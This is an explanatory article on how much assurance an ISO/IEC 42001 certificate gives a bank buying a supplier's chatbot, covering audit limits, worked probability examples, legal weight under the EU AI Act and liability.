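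An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't match either reasonable or limited assurance, because the certification rules set tasks and audit times but no limit on the risk of a wrong conclusion. A reader may still take it for reasonable assurance because it is a positive statement.

| Feature | Accountant's report under ISAE 3000 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Level of assurance | Reasonable or limited | None given |
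| Work done | A summary | No description |
| Criteria | The report identifies them | The standard, but not the client's own objectives and error limits |
| Partial problems | The accountant can qualify the conclusion and explain why | No mention of minor nonconformities |
| Detailed report for outside readers | Yes, though not always public | No, the audit report goes to the client |

The lack of a qualified opinion may matter most to a buyer. Suppose Judith, the information-security auditor, finds that the bank's supplier tests its chatbot well in English but rarely in other languages. She records a minor nonconformity, which does not block the certificate. An accountant reporting on the tests could approve them "except for" the other languages, but the supplier's certificate would look the same as one issued to a company with no nonconformities.

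Certification bodies could close some of this gap by publishing, with the client's consent, a page on what the auditors examined, how long they took and what they found. The bank could also ask for an accountant's report on the figure it cares about, such as the share of answers that misstate a fee, if the accountant has someone who can judge the test.

### How much does a certificate raise the odds?

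The value of a certificate depends on how well auditors distinguish companies with a sound AIMS from those with a deficient one. In an invented example, 1,000 companies apply, and 800 of them have a sound AIMS. Auditors pass 95% of those 800. The table compares lenient auditors, who also pass 70% of the other 200, with strict auditors, who pass 20% of them.

| | Lenient auditors | Strict auditors |
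|---|---|---|
| Sound companies that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Deficient companies that pass | 140 | 40 |
| Certificates issued | 900 | 800 |
| Share of certified companies that are sound | 84% | 95% |

A certificate from the lenient auditors raises the chance that a company is sound only from 80% to about 84%, although they correctly pass nearly every sound company. A certificate from the strict auditors raises it to 95%. In general, if s is the share of sound applicants, a the share of sound companies that pass and b the share of deficient ones that pass, the chance that a certified company is sound is

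s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

The chance that a certified applicant is sound also depends on who applies. If only half the applicants were sound, that chance would be 58% with lenient auditors and 83% with strict ones.

Nobody has published a value of b for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but pollution auditors in Gujarat did worse than the 70% assumed here when the plants paid them. They passed 93% of plants on particle pollution, although 59% of independent checks found levels over the limit. If those checks are representative, the auditors passed at least 88% of the plants that should have failed (52 of every 59).

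The bank also cares whether the chatbot works, which a sound AIMS doesn't guarantee. Suppose 90% of companies with a sound AIMS have a chatbot that stays within the bank's error limit, compared with 60% of other companies. Suppose also that a direct test of the chatbot passes 95% of chatbots within the limit and 10% of those over it. These numbers are invented too.

| What the bank knows | Chance that the chatbot stays within the limit |
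|---|---|
| Only that the supplier applied for a certificate | 84% |
| The supplier has a certificate from lenient auditors | 85% |
| The supplier has a certificate from strict auditors | 88.5% |
| The chatbot passed a direct test, with no information about a certificate | 98% |

Even an auditor who never made a mistake could raise the chance only to 90%, because some well-managed companies still have bad chatbots. The gap between the certificate and the test would shrink if good management predicted good behavior more reliably, but nobody seems to have measured how well it does.

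### What legal weight does it carry?

In the European Union, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard can have that effect only if it is referenced in the Official Journal, which happens only after the Commission has checked it against the Act.

The Commission has now done this for a different standard, EN 18286:2026, the final version of the draft prEN 18286 on quality management for providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard that supports the Act. It took effect as a harmonized standard, one with this legal status, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera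 norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the reference five days later.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not part of this work. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the AI Act. A buyer could easily be confused, because ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. CEN approved it in March 2026 without changing the text, according to the European foreword to the standard itself, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023). The letters "EN" in front of its number mean that the European standards bodies adopted it, not that it has any special effect under the AI Act.

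BSI (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with a choice of controls |
| Data management | Controls the company can choose |
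| Monitoring after a system is on the market | Evaluation of the organization's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents to the authorities | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

The certificate can still help. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that providers may cite ISO/IEC standards as supporting evidence but must show how the standards relate to the legal requirements. BSI likewise tells clients that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

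In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a defense to a company that had discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as one such framework. The defense depended on following the standard, so a certificate would only have been evidence that the company did. Colorado postponed the law in 2025, and a company that hopes to use this defense should check what the current law provides.

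### Who is liable if a certificate misleads?

A certification body must be a legal entity that a court can hold responsible for its work and have an enforceable contract with its client. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires insurance or an equivalent arrangement that covers injury, property damage and financial loss. The amount of coverage must be in proportion to the clients' turnover.

Under a note in the standard, this insurance covers only damage from organizational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. It excludes product liability, so it does not make the certification body responsible for the client's products. If the chatbot gives an account holder wrong advice, the bank would normally seek compensation from its supplier.

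The bank has no contract with the certification body, so national law determines whether it could recover losses caused by a careless audit. In the breast-implant case, the EU's top court left the same question about notified bodies to national courts.

If the supplier misrepresents its certificate, the certification body must act. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish what the supplier did or go to court. The supplier must tell the certification body without delay about major changes to its management system, but no certification rule requires the supplier to tell the bank.

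The bank can fill these gaps in its own contract. It could require the supplier to report a suspension, a narrower scope or a major change, and to keep the chatbot's error rate below an agreed limit. If the supplier broke these terms, the bank would have a claim against it without having to prove that an auditor was careless.

### False comfort or useful discipline?

The main danger is that a certificate leads a buyer to cancel its own checks, as the German retailer KiK may have done with its factory in Karachi. In the example above, a chatbot that passes the direct test has about a 2% chance of exceeding the error limit. If the bank skips the test because the supplier holds a certificate from lenient auditors, the chance is about 15%, so the bank would be safer testing the chatbot with no certificate at all.

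The case for certification is that audits make companies improve. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* argues that a certificate is valuable because an independent company checks a system that the client built. DQS sells these audits, but researchers who don't sell them also see some value in them. Surve and colleagues want auditors to go further, yet they call conformity with the standard's clauses "an essential governance baseline".

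The benefit can be larger than the earlier table suggests, because companies that fail can fix their problems and try again. The strict auditors in the example stopped 160 deficient companies. If all of them fixed their management systems and every company eventually got a certificate, 960 of the 1,000 would be sound, compared with 800 at the start. The lenient auditors stopped only 60, so the total would be 860. A certificate would then no longer distinguish one applicant from another, but the audits would still have increased the number of sound companies.

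A certified supplier should also be better able to answer the bank's questions, because it should have records of who approved the latest release and what happened after a complaint. The bank can then spend less time on the supplier's procedures and more on testing the chatbot.

How much a buyer should do beyond checking the certificate depends on what could go wrong. A shop whose employees read everything a writing assistant produces before it goes out could reasonably rely on a certificate alone, provided it has the right scope. A bank whose chatbot can block a customer's card without anyone checking first should test the chatbot, whatever certificate the supplier holds.
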